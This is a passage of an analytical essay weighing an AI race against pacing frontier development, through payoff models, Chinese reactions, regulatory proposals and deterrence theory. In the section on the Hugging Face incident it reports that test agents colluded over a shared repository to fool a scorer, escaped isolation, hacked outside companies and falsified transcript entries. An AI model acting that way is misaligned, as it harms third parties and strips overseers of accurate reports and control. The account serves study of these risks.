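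Katzke and Futerman add that the few officials or executives in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This concentration of power could undermine the liberal democracy that the race is meant to protect.

This reasoning is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to bring that kind of dominance. It is weaker against Anthropic's 2026 paper, which proposes a lead of only 12 to 24 months. Such a lead might improve a country's drones and network defences without giving China a reason to risk nuclear war. But in that case it would be an ordinary military advantage, which rivals can tolerate and offset, and it could not produce the "eternal 1991" that Amodei once hoped for.

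Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to race only if the other is racing. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0 (their table seems to print these two the wrong way round). If $p$ is the chance that the other state will hold back, a state should hold back too when

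$$10p > 2p + (1 - p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above one in nine. This is why they think that inspectors could miss a good deal and an agreement would still hold. But the payoffs assume that racing is so dangerous that even a state that races alone gains almost nothing, and supporters of racing would dispute exactly that.

### How much risk does a second racer add?

An invented example makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it to the rival is worth −5, and loss of control is worth −100. If the rival races alone, the risk of loss of control is 10 percent. A country that holds back can then expect

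$$0.10 \times (-100) + 0.90 \times (-5) = -14.5$$

If the country joins the race, each side has an equal chance of winning, so a race that ends with humans still in control is worth 2.5 on average. Let $r$ be the risk of loss of control when both are racing. Joining is then worth

$$-100r + 2.5(1 - r) = 2.5 - 102.5r$$

This is better than −14.5 only if $r$ is less than about 16.6 percent.

The country should therefore join if its own racing adds less than 6.6 percentage points to the risk, and hold back if it adds more. It faces the rival's 10 percent either way. This is how two people can agree that AI is extremely dangerous and still disagree about racing. The limit depends on the other numbers too:

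| Change to the example | Value of holding back | Join if the joint risk is below | Most that joining may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.5 | 16.6% | 6.6 points |
| Rival's risk alone is 30% | −33.5 | 35.1% | 5.1 points |
| Loss of control is worth −1,000 | −104.5 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |
| Winning is worth 2 and losing −1 | −10.9 | 11.3% | 1.3 points |
| Losing is worth −50 | −55 | 43.8% | 33.8 points |
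| Losing is worth −100 | −100 | 100% | 90 points |

If neither country races, nothing changes, and the outcome is worth 0. Racing alone is worth −1 with the original numbers, so neither country wants to start. This is the trust dilemma as long as $r$ is below 16.6 percent. Above that level, a country should hold back even if its rival is racing, and the example becomes Tegmark's suicide race. If racing alone carried a risk of only 5 percent, it would be worth 4.5, and each country would be tempted to race even if the other held back.

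Joining the race could also reduce the risk. Suppose a careful country would lose control of its AI 4 percent of the time if it finished first, compared with 10 percent for its rival. If each were equally likely to win, joining would lower the overall risk from 10 percent to 7 percent, as long as neither side became more reckless under pressure. Holding back would be safer only if the pressure raised both countries' risks by more than about 43 percent. Aschenbrenner relies on something like this when he says that a healthy lead would let the United States take its time over safety.

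Rendall and colleagues expect the pressure to be considerable because unsafe AGI is quicker and easier to build than safe AGI. A race would also divert money and people from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. They doubt that Washington would use a lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. They write that the Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A careful company can keep its risk at 4 percent only if its government gives it enough time.

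Roussel and colleagues have built a fuller model of the same choice, in which a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When two states are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than catastrophe, both race, even if they expect it to end in ruin. When one is clearly ahead and fears loss of control, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. If loss of control would be harmful enough, both pause. These results partly support Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows caution, but also the worry that a rival would exploit that caution. The 15 percent figure comes from expert surveys, and two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Nobody has measured well how much a second racer adds to the risk.

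### Lead in what?

Another objection to racing would apply even if AI were perfectly controllable. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei treats a Chinese "lead in AI" as a grave danger without explaining what China would be leading in. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and he wants democracies to have the drones and cyber defences to match China's.

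One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard would ask whether a supposed lead works outside a benchmark, whether the country can deploy it at scale, whether it can beat the other side's countermeasures and whether it will outlast the next model release. If China could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, China would have a serious advantage regardless of its position on a general index.

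He also thinks Amodei neglects the other sources of national power. Before a country can use AI-driven drones, it has to obtain the minerals, make the parts, power the factories, train the units and get them and the drones to the battlefield. Energy, engineering talent and alliances all matter, and a better model does not supply them. Supporters of a lead could reply that the same general-purpose model can help design drones, find software flaws and plan supply routes. This is plausible for design and planning, but power stations and shipyards take years to build however good the plans are.

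Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but assumes that China's AI will obey the state. This is a little unfair, because Amodei does say in the passage Bauschard quotes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. However, he writes in the same sentence that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, which is generous because nobody has solved the problem.

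*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's policy papers to religious doctrine because they state unquestioned beliefs with confidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI capabilities, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead.

If Bauschard is right, supporters of racing overestimate both the value of a lead in models and the harm of falling behind. When winning is worth only 2 and losing −1, joining the race becomes a mistake once it adds more than 1.3 points to the risk. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for both states to pause.

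### How Chinese state media read the call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei asked companies to slow the development of frontier AI, but also asked Washington to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on distillation. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called this a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the tabloid said Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and shut China out of global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

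Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) collects criticism from Chinese experts. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by trying to hold China back while admitting that pacing AI worldwide will require its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thinks companies gain by making AI sound dangerous, since a company that governments regard as "strategic infrastructure" can get a higher valuation.

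Two days after the essay came out, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports Guo's remarks alongside President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, and argues, much as Tegmark does, that naming a winner would not make the shared risks disappear.

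*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts see no real difference between the American executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse to. They believe both groups want to contain China. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) objects that their companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models and stock market listings.

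State media are not neutral on this subject, and their reporters choose which experts to quote. None of the experts in Chen's and Qi's articles suggests that China should slow down too. At least one part of the Chinese technology press was also much warmer towards Amodei's January essay. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that AI Era, an influential account on the messaging service WeChat, summarised the essay faithfully and called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he already supported chip controls.

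Xiang's charge of contradiction is still hard to answer. Amodei wrote that his measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, and a Chinese official who read that would have little reason to treat the rest of the essay as an offer.

### Dictatorship, and a rival that keeps going

In the invented example, losing to the rival is worth −5, but supporters of a democratic lead often think it would be far worse. If losing the race means living forever under a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, as Amodei fears, it may be as bad as loss of control. A country that values both at −100 should join the race at any joint risk short of certainty, because joining gives it some chance of avoiding both.

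Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States believes that its own superintelligence project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept this reasoning for a state acting alone, but hope that an agreement could remove the 20 percent risk.

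People have long disagreed about whether defeat can be as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. A conquered people, unlike an extinct one, may one day recover, but that difference matters less if AI can make a dictatorship permanent.

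The disagreement is also about which outcome is more likely. One reader commented under *The Hopium Wars* that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs would find Tegmark's priorities backwards. But the two dangers are connected. A dictator also needs AI that obeys, so the harder AI is to control, the less likely it is to keep anyone in power. Winning the race would not remove the danger of dictatorship. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of AI-enabled totalitarianism reasonable, but warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

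The other reply to Tegmark is that one country's restraint does not stop its rival. Qi reports that the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge over China, and Amodei has called the possibility that China won't slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. But American restraint would probably have some effect on China, because if Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models, those laboratories would have less to copy.

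Restraint need not mean giving up military AI. Tegmark would keep building tools as fast as possible, and Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But the useful tools are hard to separate from the dangerous general systems. Claude Mythos Preview is skilled at hacking, but it is a general-purpose model, and a country that stopped building such models would need another way to find the flaws in its own networks before others do.

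## The case for slower development and deployment

Advocates of pacing want countries to keep building frontier models, but more slowly. Some of their reasons support slower development, while others support only a slower release.

### What the time would be for

Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, needs slower development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, makes the basic argument that developers need enough time at each stage to make progress on safety. If a company postpones a release but keeps training stronger models, its alignment researchers get no relief, because the models they have to understand keep changing.

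The need for outside testing can be a reason to slow either deployment or development, depending on the risk being tested. Tests of whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon only have to finish before the public gets access. But testers checking whether the model might break out of the company's own computers have to finish before the company uses it internally, which delays the research the model would have helped with.

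Legislatures need far more time to act than testers do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the speed of AI progress. AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier, he writes, and they now produce most of the code at the leading AI companies. Slower deployment would give lawmakers time to deal with lost jobs or police use of AI. But the public can only have a say in whether superintelligence is built before someone builds it, so slowing deployment alone would not give the public more time to decide.

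A common delay would ease some of the pressure on companies and governments that want to test for longer but fear that a rival will release first. A rule covering only releases would help, but companies would still be tempted to skip tests on models they use only in-house.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. These were Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one at the safety group Redwood Research wrote the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,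 2026).

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of unnoticed flaws in the test. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for each other in a software repository they all used. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. (The check they were trying to get round apparently did not exist.)

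The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90 percent of those active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a general inclination to help other agents and a belief that the cheating research would be useful to all of them. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, to get information for the others. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, though only on a small scale.

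The agents' behavior is Amodei's main evidence that AI companies must slow down. He calls them a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group, but the investigators found that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and that agents recruiting others for risky experiments often picked ones that had nearly used up their budget and so had little to lose. Amodei worries most about a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable, which he thinks could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers within 6 to 12 months. The investigation could not test this forecast. But it found that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, so testing one agent at a time may understate the danger.

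The incident is better evidence for slower development than for slower deployment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a rule about releases would have made no difference. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, and a company can improve isolation without slowing down, but it may not do so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to a shared message board, and learned of that access only after the attack.

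The investigation also gives some idea of how long outside scrutiny takes. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. METR had documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

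### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison later put the number at 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

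The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The argument for starting early is that companies and governments cannot improvise a way to slow down together once they urgently need one.

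By September Amodei thought the time had come to slow development. He had seen little sense in the idea in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He asked then what anyone would do with the time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and Amodei likens studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

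This argument could justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, because the next generation of models will always be a better research subject than the present one. The Hugging Face incident is a fairly good reason not to wait, because researchers now have plenty of bad behaviour to explain before they need a stronger model.

Amodei's other reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. Anthropic warned about this in June and asked companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, but critics were unconvinced, according to the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. The evidence is now better. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This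 is a large effect but well short of a runaway process, and Amodei accepts that models cannot yet build their successors without people.

His plan in September had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent.
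2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify them.

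Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, embedded evaluators. Evaluators do not slow development or deployment by themselves, but without them a company would have to trust its competitors' claims that they had slowed down too.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would limit both the use of AI to improve AI and the growth of capabilities in general. In *AI*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) explains that companies would have to assess a model when they began to train it or use it internally, long before they sold it. The government could block a training run as well as a release, which Parekh calls close to a licence to train.

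To limit self-improvement, Amodei would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days. Suppose that a company takes $g$ days to build a new model with the help of the last one, and has to wait $w$ days before it can begin. It can then build at most

$$\frac{365}{g + w}$$

generations a year. The table gives the results for a few invented values of $g$.

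| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 a year | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait for each generation of AI would have little effect while generations take months to develop, but a large effect if AI ever cut that to days. A company could never get through much more than four generations a year, however good its AI became at research. Staff and older models would keep working during the wait, which would weaken its effect.

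An agency would limit capabilities more generally by stopping companies from training or deploying models that passed certain thresholds without matching gains in safety. In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. But thresholds are harder to apply, since a regulator can count chips much more easily than it can measure safety.

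OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, it includes no waiting period, no role for government and no means of enforcement.

### What the companies have held back

Anthropic has slowed its development in two ways. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it will not use a new frontier model for research on making models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. It may still use the model for safety and security work during those days. This exception is sensible but imperfect, because safety work such as finding faults in a training system may also make the next model more capable.

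Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Parekh notes that Amodei calls all these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), which is reasonable in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14 days are less impressive compared with the 60 to 90 he wants the law to require, and The Straits Times interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so its investors seem to have taken the news well.

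OpenAI has also slowed down. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, and that in August it was slowing both development and release because of security and alignment concerns. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of more deception and of trouble staying within authorised tasks.

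This was a case of slower deployment, since OpenAI had already built the model. The newsletter A Moveable Feed, in *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), instead described it as a company slowing development because it could not trust a model's behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is encouraging that the tests found a problem and the company acted on it, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a later model had passed.

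### Pacing or a halt

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also distinguishes pacing from stopping. In his November essay, Amodei calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

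People who want a halt don't think slowing down is enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them in detail, so they cannot choose what a superintelligence would want. They also argue that nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. If they are right, a slower pace would delay the disaster by only a year or two. They want an international ban instead.

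The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under Amodei's thresholds, a regulator would have to judge whether a model's safety had kept up with its abilities. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put considerable effort into falsifying records that a regulator might use to make that judgment.

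Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals but thinks Amodei gives no argument for his optimistic claim that careful operation can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate", and that by racing towards superintelligence Anthropic induces others to race too.

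A supporter of pacing could accept much of this and still prefer to start with a speed limit. Enforcing one requires mostly the same inspectors and legal powers as enforcing a halt, and a legislature may agree to a speed limit long before it would consider a halt. OpenAI's *Our principles* also anticipates periods in which developers and governments would have to solve serious safety problems before going further, and pacing would then amount to a temporary halt.

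### Lost benefits

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a short delay will lead to many preventable deaths.

A simple calculation shows when the delay might still be worth it. Suppose that safe AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 100 years, that losing control would forfeit all of them, and that the risk of losing control is 10 percent. Going ahead now is worth $0.9 \times 100 = 90$ years of benefits. Waiting a year leaves 99 years of benefits, so waiting is better if the risk falls below about 9.1 percent, a reduction of less than one percentage point. Someone who counts only the next 20 years would need the risk to fall below about 5.3 percent. A patient who will die within the year gains nothing from the delay, however much the risk falls,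 and the benefits to others cannot compensate for that.

Slower development also sacrifices fewer benefits if companies keep deploying the models they already have. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* takes roughly this view, arguing that AI at about today's level should spread everywhere with little extra regulation, while superintelligence is a separate problem. Hospitals and laboratories could spend years learning to use existing models well. Slower deployment sacrifices benefits sooner, because it withholds a tool that already exists.

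Delaying release may also deprive developers of lessons about safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for releasing models step by step, so that developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. This is a reasonable objection to long delays. But developers also need time to learn from each release before they build the next model, so the same principle supports slower development.

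### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it. Evaluators, audits and months of delay burden a new company more than an established one, and a rule that slowed everybody equally would keep the present leaders in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked for a slower one. Unlike Sacks, Karpf thinks the race is dangerous and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself.

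Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. They would also give the government power to stop Anthropic's own training runs, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. A company trying to capture its regulator would not normally ask for either. A capability threshold also affects the most capable company first, which would tend to help its competitors catch up. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against limits on the rate of progress that the leading companies agree among themselves, because those could work much like a cartel.

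The evaluators could also become too close to the companies. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models for their experiments, worth about $400,000. To their credit, they disclose that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that not wanting to discourage future investigations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not need to protect its relationships with companies in this way.

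### Would anyone use the time well?

Amodei warns against slowing down as an empty exercise. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many with the help of its models. This work is useful, and some of it might prevent a break-out like the one at OpenAI. But we learn much less from it about alignment, because a company can secure its own computers without knowing why its agents would attack someone else's.

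Six weeks may be enough to repair software and retrain a filter. But it is very little time to work out why hundreds of agents joined an attack they had described as unethical in their own reasoning, and too little for Congress to pass a law. The gains Amodei hopes for depend on an extra year or two, which no company has offered to take by itself. Even then, regulators would struggle to tell whether the time had been used well, because there is no agreed measure of how well a model is aligned.

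## Does an AI lead deter a rival or provoke it?

Supporters and critics of a democratic lead disagree about how the Chinese government would behave as it fell behind. It might give up plans it could no longer carry out, such as an invasion of Taiwan. Or it might try to stop the lead from growing while it still could, by sabotaging American AI projects or even going to war. No nuclear-armed state has yet faced this choice over AI, so the evidence comes mostly from bargaining theory, the history of nuclear weapons and tests of current models.

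### What a deterrent needs

To deter a rival, a state must be able to carry out its threat, and the rival must expect it to do so. The rival must also know what the threat is and what would trigger it, and believe that holding back will keep it safe. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to work on superintelligence, likewise treats deterrence as a clearly communicated red line backed by a credible commitment to impose consequences for crossing it.

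An AI lead could support two kinds of deterrence. Software that finds landing ships and steers drones at them would help Taiwan defeat an invasion, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Software that shuts down Chinese power stations would make China suffer for invading, which they call deterrence by punishment. Denial is much more credible because a country under attack will use the drones it has, whereas an American president who blacked out Shanghai would have to expect a similar attack on a city like Chicago.

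The published versions of the entente strategy say little about what would trigger the threat. A Chinese official could not learn from Anthropic's 2026 paper whether a blockade of Taiwan, the seizure of a reef, or another intrusion into American water systems would trigger it.

Assurance is the hardest requirement for an AI lead to meet. The troops in West Berlin could deter a Soviet attack without frightening Moscow because the garrison was plainly too small to invade Russia. A general lead in AI would improve American offence as well as defence, and Beijing would have to take Washington's word that it did not intend to attack.

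### Secret and short-lived capabilities

The United States could test hydrogen bombs in public without making them less destructive. But an attack on a computer network depends on flaws the defender has not fixed, so a state that demonstrates a particular attack usually cannot use it again. If the state keeps the attack secret, the rival cannot take it into account.

A government can limit how much a demonstration helps its rival by showing what its models can do without revealing which flaws they found. The rival can repair a known flaw, but it has no quick fix for an opponent that can keep finding new ones. Even so, the demonstration warns the rival to strengthen its defences. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after AISI published its latest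 hacking results in December. Chinese network administrators can read the same results and could respond in the same way.

These capabilities are also surpassed quickly. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with weak defences. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two newer models were breaking into a much better defended network every time. Open-weight models have also been catching up. In 2025 AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind on hacking, and in July 2026 it measured a smaller gap.

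A follower may not even need a better model to catch up. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, asked 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness, software that guides a model through a task, then closed the gap. A government that measured its lead by ranking models without harnesses would have greatly overestimated it.

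Beijing has wanted Taiwan since 1949, so a deterrent that lasts six months would have to be replaced many times. The country leading in AI could do this if it kept advancing, but Beijing would have to keep believing in new capabilities that it had mostly not seen. A leading country that expected its advantage to expire would also be tempted to use it before then, and its rival would know that.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is rivals' uncertainty about how close each is to AGI. She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate when this uncertainty lasts a long time, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the danger because it makes developers cut corners.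 Kreps's proposal also requires rivals to be open with each other while racing, and each has a strong reason not to be.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find it. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. A secret AI capability is a good example of such knowledge. Another answer is the commitment problem, which is that a growing power cannot bind itself to honor a settlement once it is stronger.

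An invented example shows how this can lead to a preventive attack, one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. The rival would win a war now with probability 0.6, at a cost of 0.1, and the winner would keep the good for both periods. War is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.1$$

to the rival. Peace gives it at most 1 now, even if the leader concedes everything. In the second period the leader will offer only enough to stop the rival from fighting, which is the rival's later chance of winning, $w$, minus the cost of a war. Peace is worth at most

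$$1 + \max(0,\ w - 0.1)$$

If the leader's AI cuts the rival's chance of winning a later war to 0.1, the rival can expect to gain nothing in the second period. Peace is then worth 1.0 to the rival, less than attacking now, so it attacks. If the chance falls only to 0.4, peace is worth 1.3 and the rival waits.

| Case | War now | Peace, at most | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later odds fall to 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Attack |
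| Later odds fall to 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Either |
| Later odds fall to 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Wait |
| Later odds of 0.1, with an enforceable later transfer of 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Wait |
| Later odds of 0.1, but war costs 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |
| Later odds of 0.1, but present odds are only 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |

Any enforceable transfer above 0.1 in the second period would prevent the attack, and the leader would gladly make it. If war also reduces the leader's payoff by 0.1, it can expect only 0.7 from fighting now. It could concede the whole good in the first period, transfer slightly more than 0.1 in the second, and still keep nearly 0.9. But once the second period arrives, the leader no longer has any reason to make the transfer, because the rival would almost certainly lose a war over it. Both states can foresee this, so they fight although both would prefer a deal.

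In this example, the danger depends on how far the rival expects to fall. A lead of a year or two that improved American drones and network defences might resemble the fall to 0.4. Amodei's "eternal 1991", in which democracies remain dominant permanently, looks more like the fall to 0.1, so advertising that goal before reaching it is risky.

The last two rows are more reassuring. A state whose chances of winning are already poor gains little by attacking early, even if it expects them to get worse. China would have little chance of winning a general war against the United States. Its odds are better in a war over Taiwan, which is close to its own coast, and such a war would also disrupt the factories that make most of the chips behind the American lead. If the race produces a preventive war, it is more likely to start over Taiwan than with an attack on an American data centre.

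Burdette and Demelash point out in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a state might go to war either to deny AGI's advantages to a rival or to secure them for itself. Fearon's logic applies to a state that is falling behind, but a leading state worried about losing its lead could reason the same way.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it was dominant, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work. One suggestion is to write into the AI's rules that it must not help the United States overthrow foreign governments, and that it must block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. That might be enforceable in principle, but Beijing would have to verify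 the rules inside an American military system, and Washington would have to accept an AI that could refuse its orders.

Delaney also notes that a dominant state may leave a weaker one alone because subduing it isn't worth the trouble. If China kept even a few working nuclear weapons, attacking it would put American cities at risk. A share in AI's benefits could serve as the later transfer in the example, but only if China believed it would arrive.

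### Mutual assured AI malfunction

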